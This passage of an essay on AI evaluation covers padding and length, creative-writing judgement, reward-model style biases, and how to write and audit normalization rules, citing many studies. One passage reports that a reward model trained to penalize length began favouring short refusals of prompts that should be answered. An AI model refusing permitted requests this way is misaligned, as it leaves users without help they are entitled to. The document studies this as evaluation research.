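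Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so those two columns don't prove that the questions called for different lengths. Their training experiment is more persuasive. A model trained with the question-dependent rewards won 37% of its comparisons against a model trained on uncorrected rewards and lost 28%, although its answers were about 13% shorter. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and any bias it had toward longer answers would have favored the other model.

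### A rule for length

Evaluators should judge length by asking what the recipient would lose if each passage were removed. The loss might be a fact, a condition, a reason, a way to check the answer or comfort that the situation calls for. A passage is padding if the recipient would lose nothing. Evaluators should remove each piece of padding before testing the next passage. Otherwise they would count two copies of the same warning as padding, because the recipient would lose nothing if only one were removed.

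Raters should compare completeness first, so C ranks below both A and B. Between complete answers, they should prefer the one with less padding, which is A.

If the user asked for a short answer or has little time, raters should see both answers at their original lengths, and the evaluator shouldn't correct the votes for length. An answer that exceeds a requested word limit has failed part of the task. But a short answer should still mention the fire service if there is room. If the limit is too tight for everything, the answer should keep the information the user would be worst off without.

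In other comparisons, a rewriter may remove padding from both answers but should never add words or aim for a set length. The evaluator should record how many words the rewriter removed from each answer, because the edited versions of A and B are identical and only the counts, 0 and 51, show that B's reader had more to read. Evaluators who control for length statistically instead should estimate its effect separately for different kinds of question. Developers of reward models should test them on pairs in which the correct answer is the longer one, as Fein and colleagues did, before penalizing length any further.

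## Creative writing: when the wording is the work

When someone asks for a ballad, the wording is much of what they asked for. The refrain repeats after every verse without giving the reader new information, so an evaluator looking for padding might cut the repetitions and spoil the ballad.

Few people would dispute that wording is part of a ballad's quality. It is less clear how far this applies to advertisements, speeches and essays, where some of the wording matters for its own sake and some only has to be accurate.

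Suppose someone asks for four lines about a brother and his boat, and a model writes:

> My brother says he'll never sell the boat.
> He's kept it dry. He's painted it each spring.
> He's asked four men this week if it will float
> and what, just out of interest, it would bring.

### The case against paraphrase

The American critic Cleanth Brooks gave the best-known argument that a poem can't be put into other words in *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of his 1947 book *The Well Wrought Urn*. It runs roughly like this:

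1. Whatever statement we extract from a poem, the poem's imagery and rhythm pull against it and qualify it.
2. The poem works out these tensions over time, as a play or a piece of music does, and not by logic.
3. A reader who follows this process has an experience, which is more than receiving a statement about one.
4. A paraphrase supplies only the statement.
5. A paraphrase therefore leaves out what is essential to the poem.

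The boat stanza is slight, but it illustrates the first step. The paraphrase "The brother won't sell" repeats what he says, which the last line undermines. "The brother secretly wants to sell" is closer, but he paints the boat every spring, so it isn't clear that he wants to be rid of it.

Brooks accepted paraphrases as pointers to a poem, as long as nobody mistook one for the poem's core. Later defenders make the stronger claim that form and content are inseparable, so changing the words always changes what the poem says. Lamarque (2015), in *Semantic Finegrainedness and Poetic Value*, treats this as a convention of reading. People reading a poem as a poem attend to its exact words and their order, whereas they would accept any wording of a timetable that gives the right time. His example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that a grammatical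 sentence can be meaningless. The poet John Hollander put it into a three-line poem, and readers began to look for connections between its colours and its sleepers.

The philosopher Peter Kivy rejected the strong claim. In *Paraphrasing Poetry (for Profit and Pleasure)* (2011), he argues that anything said in a poem can be said in other words. In *Poetic Thickness*, McGregor sets out Kivy's objections and tries to answer them. One objection is that the strong claim is circular, because if reading a poem properly means finding its form and content fused, proper readers will find them fused by definition. Lamarque's convention is open to the same objection, and Kivy replies that competent readers read poems in many ways.

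Kivy also offers a counterexample, the Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurean physics into verse and compared the verse to the honey a doctor uses to get a child to swallow bitter wormwood. His readers could take away the physics without the verse. Lamarque answers that they would then be reading the work as philosophy. Whoever is right, the distinction is useful to an evaluator, who can usually tell from a request which kind of reading the person has in mind.

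Currie and Frascaroli (2021), in *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, accept that every paraphrase of a poem leaves out some of its meaning. With some hesitation, they doubt that any particular part of the meaning escapes every paraphrase. When T. S. Eliot writes of three white leopards sitting under a juniper tree, readers assume that the leopards are above ground. A paraphrase could include this, but it would then suggest that leopards sometimes sit underground. Each missing piece of meaning can therefore be put into words, but no single paraphrase can include them all.

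They argue that no paraphrase preserves the poet's achievement in expressing the meaning in exactly those words. Similarly, we admire an archer for hitting the target from a distance, but not someone who walks up and pushes the arrow in by hand.

### The weaker claim is enough

An evaluator can treat a poem's wording as part of its quality without settling whether form and content are inseparable. Even critics of that claim accept that part of a poem's value lies in its wording. Kivy, in a passage that Lamarque quotes, says that nobody paraphrases a poem to provide "an alternative way of experiencing the poem".

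A poem's wording is part of what makes it good. Neutral rewriting replaces that wording, so raters comparing two rewritten poems can't see everything that makes one better, even if the rewrites keep every shade of meaning.

On its own, the weaker claim would protect the presentation of too many answers, since an elegant sentence about tax also owes some of its value to its wording. Currie and Frascaroli put poetry at the top of a scale that includes every kind of utterance. An evaluator can use the request to place an answer on that scale, because someone who asks for a poem is asking for wording worth attending to in a way that someone who asks about tax is not.

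Here is the boat stanza after neutral rewriting:

> My brother says that he will never sell the boat. He has kept it dry and painted it every spring. This week, out of interest, he asked four men how much it would sell for and whether it would float.

Every claim is still there, but much else has gone:

- **Rhythm.** The stanza has five beats to a line, and "bring" completes a rhyme that the reader has been expecting since "spring".
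- **Timing.** The stanza saves the question about money for its last word. In the rewrite that question comes earlier, and the sentence trails off into whether the boat floats.
- **Point of view.** "Just out of interest" is the brother's own excuse, which the speaker repeats with a straight face. The rewrite reports it as his real motive.
- **Irony.** The brother avoids the word "sell" when he asks about the price, and the reader catches him. The rewrite uses "sell" both times, which leaves the reader nothing to catch.

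Scoring these qualities separately wouldn't solve the problem either. McGregor reprints an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who wrote nonsense verse that closely follows the sound of a stanza by Milton. One line, "Telamba-taras oderwainto wearing", has nearly the same rhythm as Milton's line but almost none of its value, because readers hear rhythm together with sense. Raters should therefore judge a stanza as a whole, and can name its qualities afterwards to explain their choice.

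An evaluator can still remove text outside the work, such as an opening "Here's your poem! 🌊" and a closing offer to write another. Line breaks, punctuation and spelling should stay exactly as the model wrote them.

### When only part of the answer is creative

Suppose a company asks for a marketing email about a backpack that weighs 900 grams and has a one-year guarantee. One answer reads, "Nine hundred grams. You'll check twice that you packed it." Another advertises a lifetime guarantee.

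Neutral rewriting is useful here for checking facts. An annotator lists each email's factual claims in plain words and checks them against the company's information. Raters then compare the original emails, knowing which claims are false. The lifetime guarantee counts as an error however well the sentence reads, but "You'll check twice" doesn't, because it isn't a factual promise.

Advertisements raise another problem because companies pay for them to influence people, and presentation that influences people without helping them usually deserves no credit. The evaluator can ask whether the customers, rather than the company, would still accept the influence once they understood it. They would probably accept a joke about weight, but not an invented deadline.

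Listeners can't turn back a page, so repetition that would be padding in a memo may help them follow a speech. Raters should hear both speeches read aloud by the same person. They also need to know which facts the speaker supplied. If a bride's father supplies two memories for a wedding speech, a third that the model made up is an error, and he may discover it in front of the guests. But some requests call for invention, such as a prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) for a graduation speech that requires two detailed personal stories and supplies neither.

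An essay in a requested voice should be judged separately on its voice and its argument. Suppose someone wants a weary night nurse to argue that hospitals should serve hot meals at 3 a.m. The weariness is constitutive presentation, and the nurse may exaggerate how bad the sandwiches are. But any study the essay cites must exist, and its findings must support the argument. A checker can test the argument by listing the essay's claims and reasons, without neutralizing the voice. The checker should keep any gaps in the reasoning when making the list, not fill them.

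### Keeping the wording and equalizing the rest

WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark by Ying and colleagues, does roughly the reverse of neutral rewriting. It pairs texts that are as equal as possible in grammar, factual accuracy and length, so that the remaining difference is creative quality. The researchers selected suitable pairs rather than rewording any texts. They first released the benchmark in October 2025, with 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

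Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to product reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked. Twenty AI models then wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers because they had serious grammatical mistakes, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt.

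Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining answers from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and publishable). A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

The preferred and rejected texts were only loosely matched. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 962 and 792. A judge that chose by length alone might therefore do better than chance. The scoring guide also gives 1 point to texts with faults such as being in the wrong language, so some of the rejected texts may have had more serious faults than dull writing.

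The table shows how often reward models gave the preferred text the higher score, where guessing would give 50%. Standard models return only a score, while reasoning models write out an assessment first.

| | English | Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models (average of 4) | 52.3% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning reward models (average of 3) | 67.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |
| Best reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% | 77.6% |

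Ying and colleagues contrast 52.7% for standard models with 81.8% for reasoning ones. But the first figure is an average over four models and two languages, and the second is the best model's score in English. A like-for-like comparison of the averages gives 52.7% and 64.6%, which is still a clear difference. (Two of the standard models have almost identical English results in every genre. This looks like a copying mistake, so their average may be slightly off.)

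Ying and colleagues think standard reward models have mostly learned to detect errors. That would explain why such models can reach 95% on tests of safety, facts and following instructions, yet do little better than guessing once the errors are gone.

It is less clear that writing out reasons solves the problem. The researchers also tested 14 general-purpose AI models as judges. They averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. The best reward model's training may matter as much as its reasoning.

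The results for single genres are even less certain. Two standard models scored 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry, but those percentages are consistent with 2 and 9 correct choices out of only 11 pairs.

Newer judges haven't done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, on 526 of the pairs. The models averaged about 58%, with or without a scoring guide. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier verdict on 46% of the pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, but a developer should still check any AI judge against human readers before trusting it with fiction.

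### Trained writers and general readers disagree

Human readers don't share a single standard either. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people with an MFA, the usual American graduate degree in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a second condition, which covered 30 of the authors, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

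Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing who had written them. They judged which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage:

| | Trained readers: quality | Trained readers: style | General readers: quality | General readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
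| AI with instructions and examples | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The first row is converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but it amounts to choosing the human passage a little over 70% of the time.

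The two groups disagreed most about the quality of ordinary AI writing, which general readers slightly preferred and trained readers clearly didn't. Both groups preferred the writing of the fine-tuned AI, though trained readers did so by a smaller margin.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison, but counts the majority verdict on each pair. Before fine-tuning, trained readers judged the human passage better written in 83% of pairs, and general readers in 44%. After fine-tuning, the figures fell to 38% and 31%. The remaining gap between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but there were only 90 pairs.

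Earlier studies summarised in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reached conflicting conclusions. Average readers sometimes preferred AI writing even to Shakespeare's, while literary experts favoured professional writers. The paper's own analysis found a group of mostly lay readers who valued rich vocabulary and text that was easy to read.

The trained readers were not necessarily right. They had also written the human passages, so even though they never judged their own, they may have been rewarding the taste of their own writing programmes. Judges should be chosen to suit the intended audience, which means readers like these for a literary magazine and card buyers for a company that sells birthday cards.

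### Ornate cliché

Leaving creative work untouched has an obvious risk, which is that raters may reward ornament here too. Suppose a second model answers the request about the boat:

> Her weathered hull still whispers of the sea,
> a silent keeper of our golden years,
> where every wave's a cherished memory
> and every tide is salted with our tears.

This stanza scans and rhymes as well as the first, and sounds more like many people's idea of a poem. But it could be about any family's boat, and it leaves out the brother. A neutral rewrite, such as "The old boat reminds the family of happy and sad times at sea," would show how little it contains. This is the best argument for rewriting creative work, but Burns's red rose looks just as thin in paraphrase, so a rewrite can't be used to tell an empty poem from a good one.

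Trained readers offer some protection. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, they marked down passages that an AI detector flagged as machine-written, and general readers did this much less. The density of clichés and similar features of style accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and trained readers' preferences before fine-tuning, and for almost none afterwards, so most of what put these readers off must have been something else.

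Hiding the author's identity removes one source of prejudice, but readers can still notice the familiar habits of AI writing. The detector flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Some trained readers may also have recognized AI writing and disliked it for that reason. This matters less when both texts come from AI models.

Recruiting several readers also helps, especially if they are general readers. Their agreement about quality was 0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, compared with 0.41 among trained readers. By a rough calculation, a panel would need about 24 general readers to give a verdict as repeatable as that of three trained ones. But a larger panel reduces only the effect of random disagreement, and won't correct a preference that most general readers may share, such as a slight one for images like whispering hulls.

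### Sameness shows only in a pile

A rater in a pairwise comparison sees only one text from each model, so they can't tell whether a model writes the same thing every time. If every story a model writes ends with someone looking out to sea, each ending may still win its comparison. The same was true of OpenAI's goblins, since one goblin in an answer can be charming.

Evaluators should therefore also judge creative work in batches. They can give two models the same twenty varied prompts, show readers all twenty texts from each, and ask which set they would rather keep reading. The readers should also note names, images and endings that recur. Counting repeated words will catch some of these, but not a habit such as ending every story about a family quarrel with a reconciliation.

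How much sameness should count depends on who is reading. A couple who want one poem for their wedding will never see the other nineteen poems and may be delighted with theirs. A magazine editor will see them all, and so will the developer. The developer's reward model scores one text at a time, so it could train the system to use the same high-scoring ending everywhere.

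## Writing the normalization rule and checking it

An evaluator who treats each kind of task differently makes many small decisions, and can easily bias them toward a preferred model without noticing. A normalization rule puts those decisions in writing by listing, for each kind of task, which presentation features the evaluator will equalize, score or leave alone.

### From prompts to treatments

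The evaluator first sorts the prompts by task and intended reader, without looking at the answers. Otherwise, when a model often uses code blocks, the evaluator could put a prompt in the programming category just because the answer contains one. If two people sort the same 100 prompts separately, their disagreements will show which categories need a clearer definition.

The next step is to list the features that vary between answers, such as length, headings, order, tone and confidence. The four questions about requests, usefulness, reflection and cost then lead to one of four treatments for each feature:

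| Treatment | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize | Gives both answers the same form, or subtracts the feature's influence from the votes | Emojis in answers to factual questions |
| Score separately | Asks raters a specific question about the feature and records the reply | Whether a comment in a program is true |
| Leave alone | Shows the feature as the model wrote it and lets it count | The wording of a poem |
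| Show both versions | Has raters check neutral rewrites for serious errors, then compare the originals | The layout of a repair guide |

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has a form that evaluators could adapt for separate scoring. An AI judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing between them. But the judge may output only a single letter, so nobody can see whether clarity outweighed accuracy. Recording all five verdicts would be better. The depth question also needs care because it uses the phrase "comprehensive coverage", which a judge could easily confuse with length.

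The evaluator should settle the rule, the rewriter's instructions and the way of counting ties before seeing any results. Four features that can each be equalized or left alone give 16 possible rankings, and someone who has seen all 16 can choose the one they prefer. The evaluator can try the rule on a few dozen pairs first, as long as those pairs are left out of the final comparison. If a mistake in the rule turns up later, the evaluator can correct it and publish the results from before and after the correction.

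Many prompts mix tasks. Suppose someone writes, "My landlord wants to raise the rent by 12%. Is that legal, and can you write a polite letter objecting?" Raters can compare neutral rewrites of the legal explanations, but they need to see the letters as the models wrote them. If a model gets the law wrong and repeats the mistake in its letter, the error should count only once. The rule also has to cover how to combine the verdicts on the explanation and the letter. Here legal accuracy should come first, because a well-written letter that cites a nonexistent rent limit won't help the tenant.

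### Counting errors with and without rewriting

Neutral rewriting corrects some votes and spoils others. To find out which effect is larger, the evaluator can have experts decide which answer is better in a sample of pairs, then have one group of raters judge the originals and another the rewrites. These invented counts show how the result can differ between tasks:

| Per 1,000 pairs | Factual questions | Tutoring |
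|---|---|---|
| Misled votes that rewriting corrects | 120 | 40 |
| Sound votes lost with the useful presentation | 20 | 90 |
| Votes spoiled because the rewriter damaged an answer | 15 | 15 |
| Net effect | 85 fewer errors | 65 more errors |

For factual questions, rewriting prevents a net 120 − 20 − 15 = 85 errors. For tutoring, the result is 40 − 90 − 15 = −65, so rewriting adds 65 errors. Even a rewriter that never damaged an answer would add 50, because most of the loss comes from the neutral style itself.

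With 1,000 pairs of each kind, rewriting everything would prevent only 20 errors overall. Rewriting only the factual answers would prevent 85.

The experts can judge a sample of 200 factual pairs instead of 1,000. That sample would contain about 24 corrected votes and 7 spoiled ones, which gives a 95% interval for the net benefit of roughly 30 to 140 fewer errors per 1,000 pairs. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that normalization corrects more votes than it spoils.

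A simple count gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong film release date, so the evaluator may want to give serious errors more weight, again choosing the weights before seeing the results. In tutoring, a later test of the students is better evidence than the experts' verdicts.

### Auditing the rewriter and the judge

In the example, the rewriter damaged 15 of 2,000 answers, or 0.75%. A small audit would probably miss this. Even if 100 rewrites are all sound, the true rate of damage could still be about 3%, or 60 damaged answers per 1,000 pairs. To rule out a rate above 0.75%, the evaluator needs about 400 sound rewrites in a row.

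For each audited answer, one person lists the claims, conditions, warnings and questions in the original. Another person, who hasn't seen the original, does the same for the rewrite. They then match the two lists and mark everything that is missing, new, weaker or stronger. The evaluator should report the share of damaged answers separately for each system, because a rewriter that damages 2% of one model's answers and 0.5% of another's gives the second model an advantage.

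*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes an easier check for answers that an AI model has rewritten in a common style. The checklist covers whether the two results are identical apart from the answer itself, and whether the model added any style of its own. These are good questions, but a model that overlooked a change while rewriting may overlook it again, so someone else should answer them.

An evaluator should also test the judge on pairs that differ only in markdown and pairs where one answer is incomplete, because a judge that calls everything a tie would pass the markdown test alone. *Judging the Judges* used both kinds. For the markdown pairs, the right verdict was a tie. The paper's bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one answer was a copy of the other with the end cut off,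 the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

### Why it helps to rewrite twice

To find out how much a feature affects a reward model's scores, a developer can have some answers rewritten to add the feature and see how the scores change. But rewriters also make changes nobody asked for.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate this with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o reword each review so that it no longer started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos as well. One review got these scores:

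| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. In fact, the typos cost 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero, because neither has typos. RATE always compares the two rewrites. For answers that originally have the feature, it averages this difference:

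```
R(Re(Re(y, without), with)) − R(Re(y, without))
```

Here y is the original answer and R is the reward model's score. Re(y, without) is y rewritten to remove the feature, and the outer Re puts the feature back. If y lacks the feature, the rewriter first adds it and then removes it.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that those changes affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption can easily fail for legal arguments, because converting them to bullets tends to remove reasoning and converting them back tends to add it, so the errors won't cancel.

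A second rewrite also can't restore a warning that the first one dropped. The comparison is then fair, but both versions are worse than the original answer.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Much of the apparent bias towards length may therefore have come from other differences between those answers. The method is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60. But it measures only how strongly a reward model responds to a feature, not whether that response is justified, which depends on readers.

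### Testing a feature on people

Suppose an answer about liquid paracetamol tells a parent to leave at least four hours between doses and give no more than four doses in 24 hours. Two versions of the answer use the same words, but only one puts the four-dose limit in bold.

The evaluator gives each participant one version at random and asks, "Your daughter had doses at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. When can she have the next one?" The correct answer is 8 a.m. the next day. Someone who noticed only the four-hour gap will say midnight. Participants then see both versions side by side, in random order, and vote for one. The vote has to come last because comparing the versions means reading the limit twice, which could affect their answers to the question.

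If 60% would reply correctly without bold and 70% with it, the number of people needed is:

```
people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)²
                 ≈ 353
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 people per group. The test should also include several different answers, since bold might help with this one and not with others.

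The votes and the replies together suggest how to treat the feature:

| Effect on votes | Effect on correct replies | Likely explanation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More votes | More correct | Bold helps, and voters like it | Leave alone |
| More votes | No worthwhile change | Bold only wins approval | Equalize |
| More votes | Fewer correct | Bold misleads people who like it | Equalize, and count the harm as a fault |
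| No change, or fewer votes | More correct | Bold helps, but voters overlook or dislike it | Score separately |
| No change | No worthwhile change | Bold hardly matters here | No treatment needed |

The Harvard physics students who learned more from the class they thought had taught them less fit the fourth row.

A small observed difference is not enough to establish "no worthwhile change." With 353 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, so an observed gain of 2 points is compatible with anything from a 5-point loss to a 9-point gain. The evaluator should decide in advance how small a benefit would still matter, and should not call the feature approval-only presentation unless the interval excludes a benefit of that size.

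Some presentation has no measurable outcome of this kind. Readers can't get a poem right or wrong, for example, so the evidence is their considered judgment of it.

### Criteria that sound sensible

When raters or AI judges score presentation separately, some criteria sound reasonable but reward features that don't make answers better. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "Canberra". One criterion covers correctness and two cover style, and the score is the share of criteria met. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 1/3.

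The method tests each proposed criterion in two ways, using AI models to write and judge the answers. In one test, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. In the other, the model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits it to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it wins in both tests.

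Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. This criterion should be dropped, because a new answer could explain in one sentence that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and splitting that sentence into two steps would not improve it. Deleting the steps from an answer built around them is a misleading test, because it leaves only "29" and makes the criterion seem essential.

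Across nine sets of benchmark pairs, the surviving criteria picked the better answer 79.2% of the time on average. The rate was 76.1% without the test that starts from a good answer, and 71.1% for criteria that a model wrote in one go. The weak point for presentation is the AI judge, because a judge that favors headings will find that they improve every answer. Readers should therefore replace the AI judge when the criterion concerns style.

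### What training on neutral text teaches

A reward model trained on neutral rewrites learns nothing about which presentation is better. Suppose its score for an answer is the sum of a content score c and a style score s. Two neutral answers have the same style, so the style score cancels:

```
(c₁ + s) − (c₂ + s) = c₁ − c₂
```

Training adjusts only this difference, so any style score fits the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that comparisons don't fully determine a reward model's scores outside the range of the data. The reward model will later have to score answers with headings, jokes and warm openings, none of which appeared in its training data.

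The reward model will still give them scores, and those probably depend partly on the language model its developers started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships. They also describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same data. When the models scored answers about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the other to variations of "Freedom".

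*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a slight preference for text from a reward model's own base model, even after accounting for the training data. Neither study tested headings or tone in isolation, but inherited preferences probably extend to style.

The effect on the trained system follows from a formula that Christian and colleagues give for the ideal result of training. For two versions of the same answer, A and B, it implies:

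```
odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β × (reward of A − reward of B))
```

β sets how strongly the reward changes the system. Suppose the starting system writes a warm version three times as often as a plain one. If both get the same reward, the odds stay at 3 to 1, so the starting system has decided the tone. If the reward model has an accidental preference for warmth, and β times the gap is 1, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, although no rater ever expressed an opinion about warmth.

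A developer could instead attach the verdicts from the neutral comparison to the original answers. The reward model then trains on ordinary text, but it can pick up a style bias again. If well-informed answers tend to have more headings, headings will predict the winner even though the raters never saw them. To prevent this, the training data also needs pairs that differ only in presentation, labeled using tests like the one with paracetamol.

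Training a system to write plainly can also change the content of its answers. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model on 519 answers in a shorter style with less formatting. Its median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. In answers about investments, warnings such as "you may lose money" became about 22 percentage points less common. Most of that gap disappeared when the original model had to write equally short answers, so the trained model probably omitted the warnings mainly because its answers were shorter. Han can't confirm from the records which model wrote each of these answers, so the 22-point figure is provisional.

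### Correcting one feature at a time

Developers can also train on ordinary text and correct the reward model's preference for particular features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured five such features separately: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, the researchers used RATE's double rewriting to produce 100 pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

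Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so models and people disagreed about lists in only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed in more than half of pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

The researchers then retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the feature. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

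| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Excessive agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The last two corrections did harm because there was little to correct. Compared with people, the reward models already favored lists about as much and agreement somewhat less. A developer should therefore measure a model's preference for each feature first, and correct it only if it exceeds people's. But the human judgments were votes, so the study doesn't establish that the lists helped anyone.

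Deleting the biased training examples can reduce accuracy. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added misleading pairs to ordinary preference data. Both answers in each pair had the same content, but the label favoured the one with bold type or a list. These pairs made up about 2% of the data, yet the resulting reward model preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

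Removing the format-biased examples brought these figures down to 49.0% and 52.5%, but accuracy also fell by between 3.7 and 7.6 points on all four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The reason is unclear, since pairs with identical content shouldn't teach a model anything about quality. Losing the bias doesn't explain the drop either. Two methods that kept the examples but suppressed the influence of formatting during training also brought both preferences close to 50%, and their average accuracy was slightly higher than the biased model's. This result is a good reason to check general accuracy after any filtering, though it is weak evidence that filtering always lowers it.

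Giving some training pairs more weight than others has its own trade-off. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* to make a reward model rely less on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the wrong answer was longer or had more formatting, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the correct answer did. They intended a shift in this direction, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

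That average included a large drop on prompts that an AI system should answer rather than refuse. When the correct answer to such a prompt was also the longer or more formatted one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The wrong answer to these prompts is a refusal, which is usually short, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length may start to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues then set separate targets for five kinds of prompt. Overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, and the loss where style agreed with correctness shrank to 5.6 points. This supports sorting prompts by task, although the separate targets lowered accuracy more on a second benchmark (by 4.3 points compared with 1.4).

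### Can a reward model match style to the request?

A reward model without style biases may still be unable to tell when a user has asked for a particular style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this ability. For each of 1,097 tasks, AI models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then given a new prompt, written so that only that answer would suit it. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers suits a longer, casual one.

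The most accurate of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, picked the matching answer 49.27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It ranked all four answers at once, and its ranking stayed the same across three wordings of the same request only 16.34% of the time. The much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and kept its ranking 57.95% of the time.

AI models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the scores may not carry over to real users. Zhou and Li also didn't check whether reward models that do better on the test produce better AI systems. But the test is well suited to checking whether normalization has made a reward model worse at recognizing the style a user asked for. A reward model that ignored style completely would score about 25%, because the four answers are meant to differ only in style. A developer can therefore run the test before and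 after normalizing the training data and look for a drop towards 25%.
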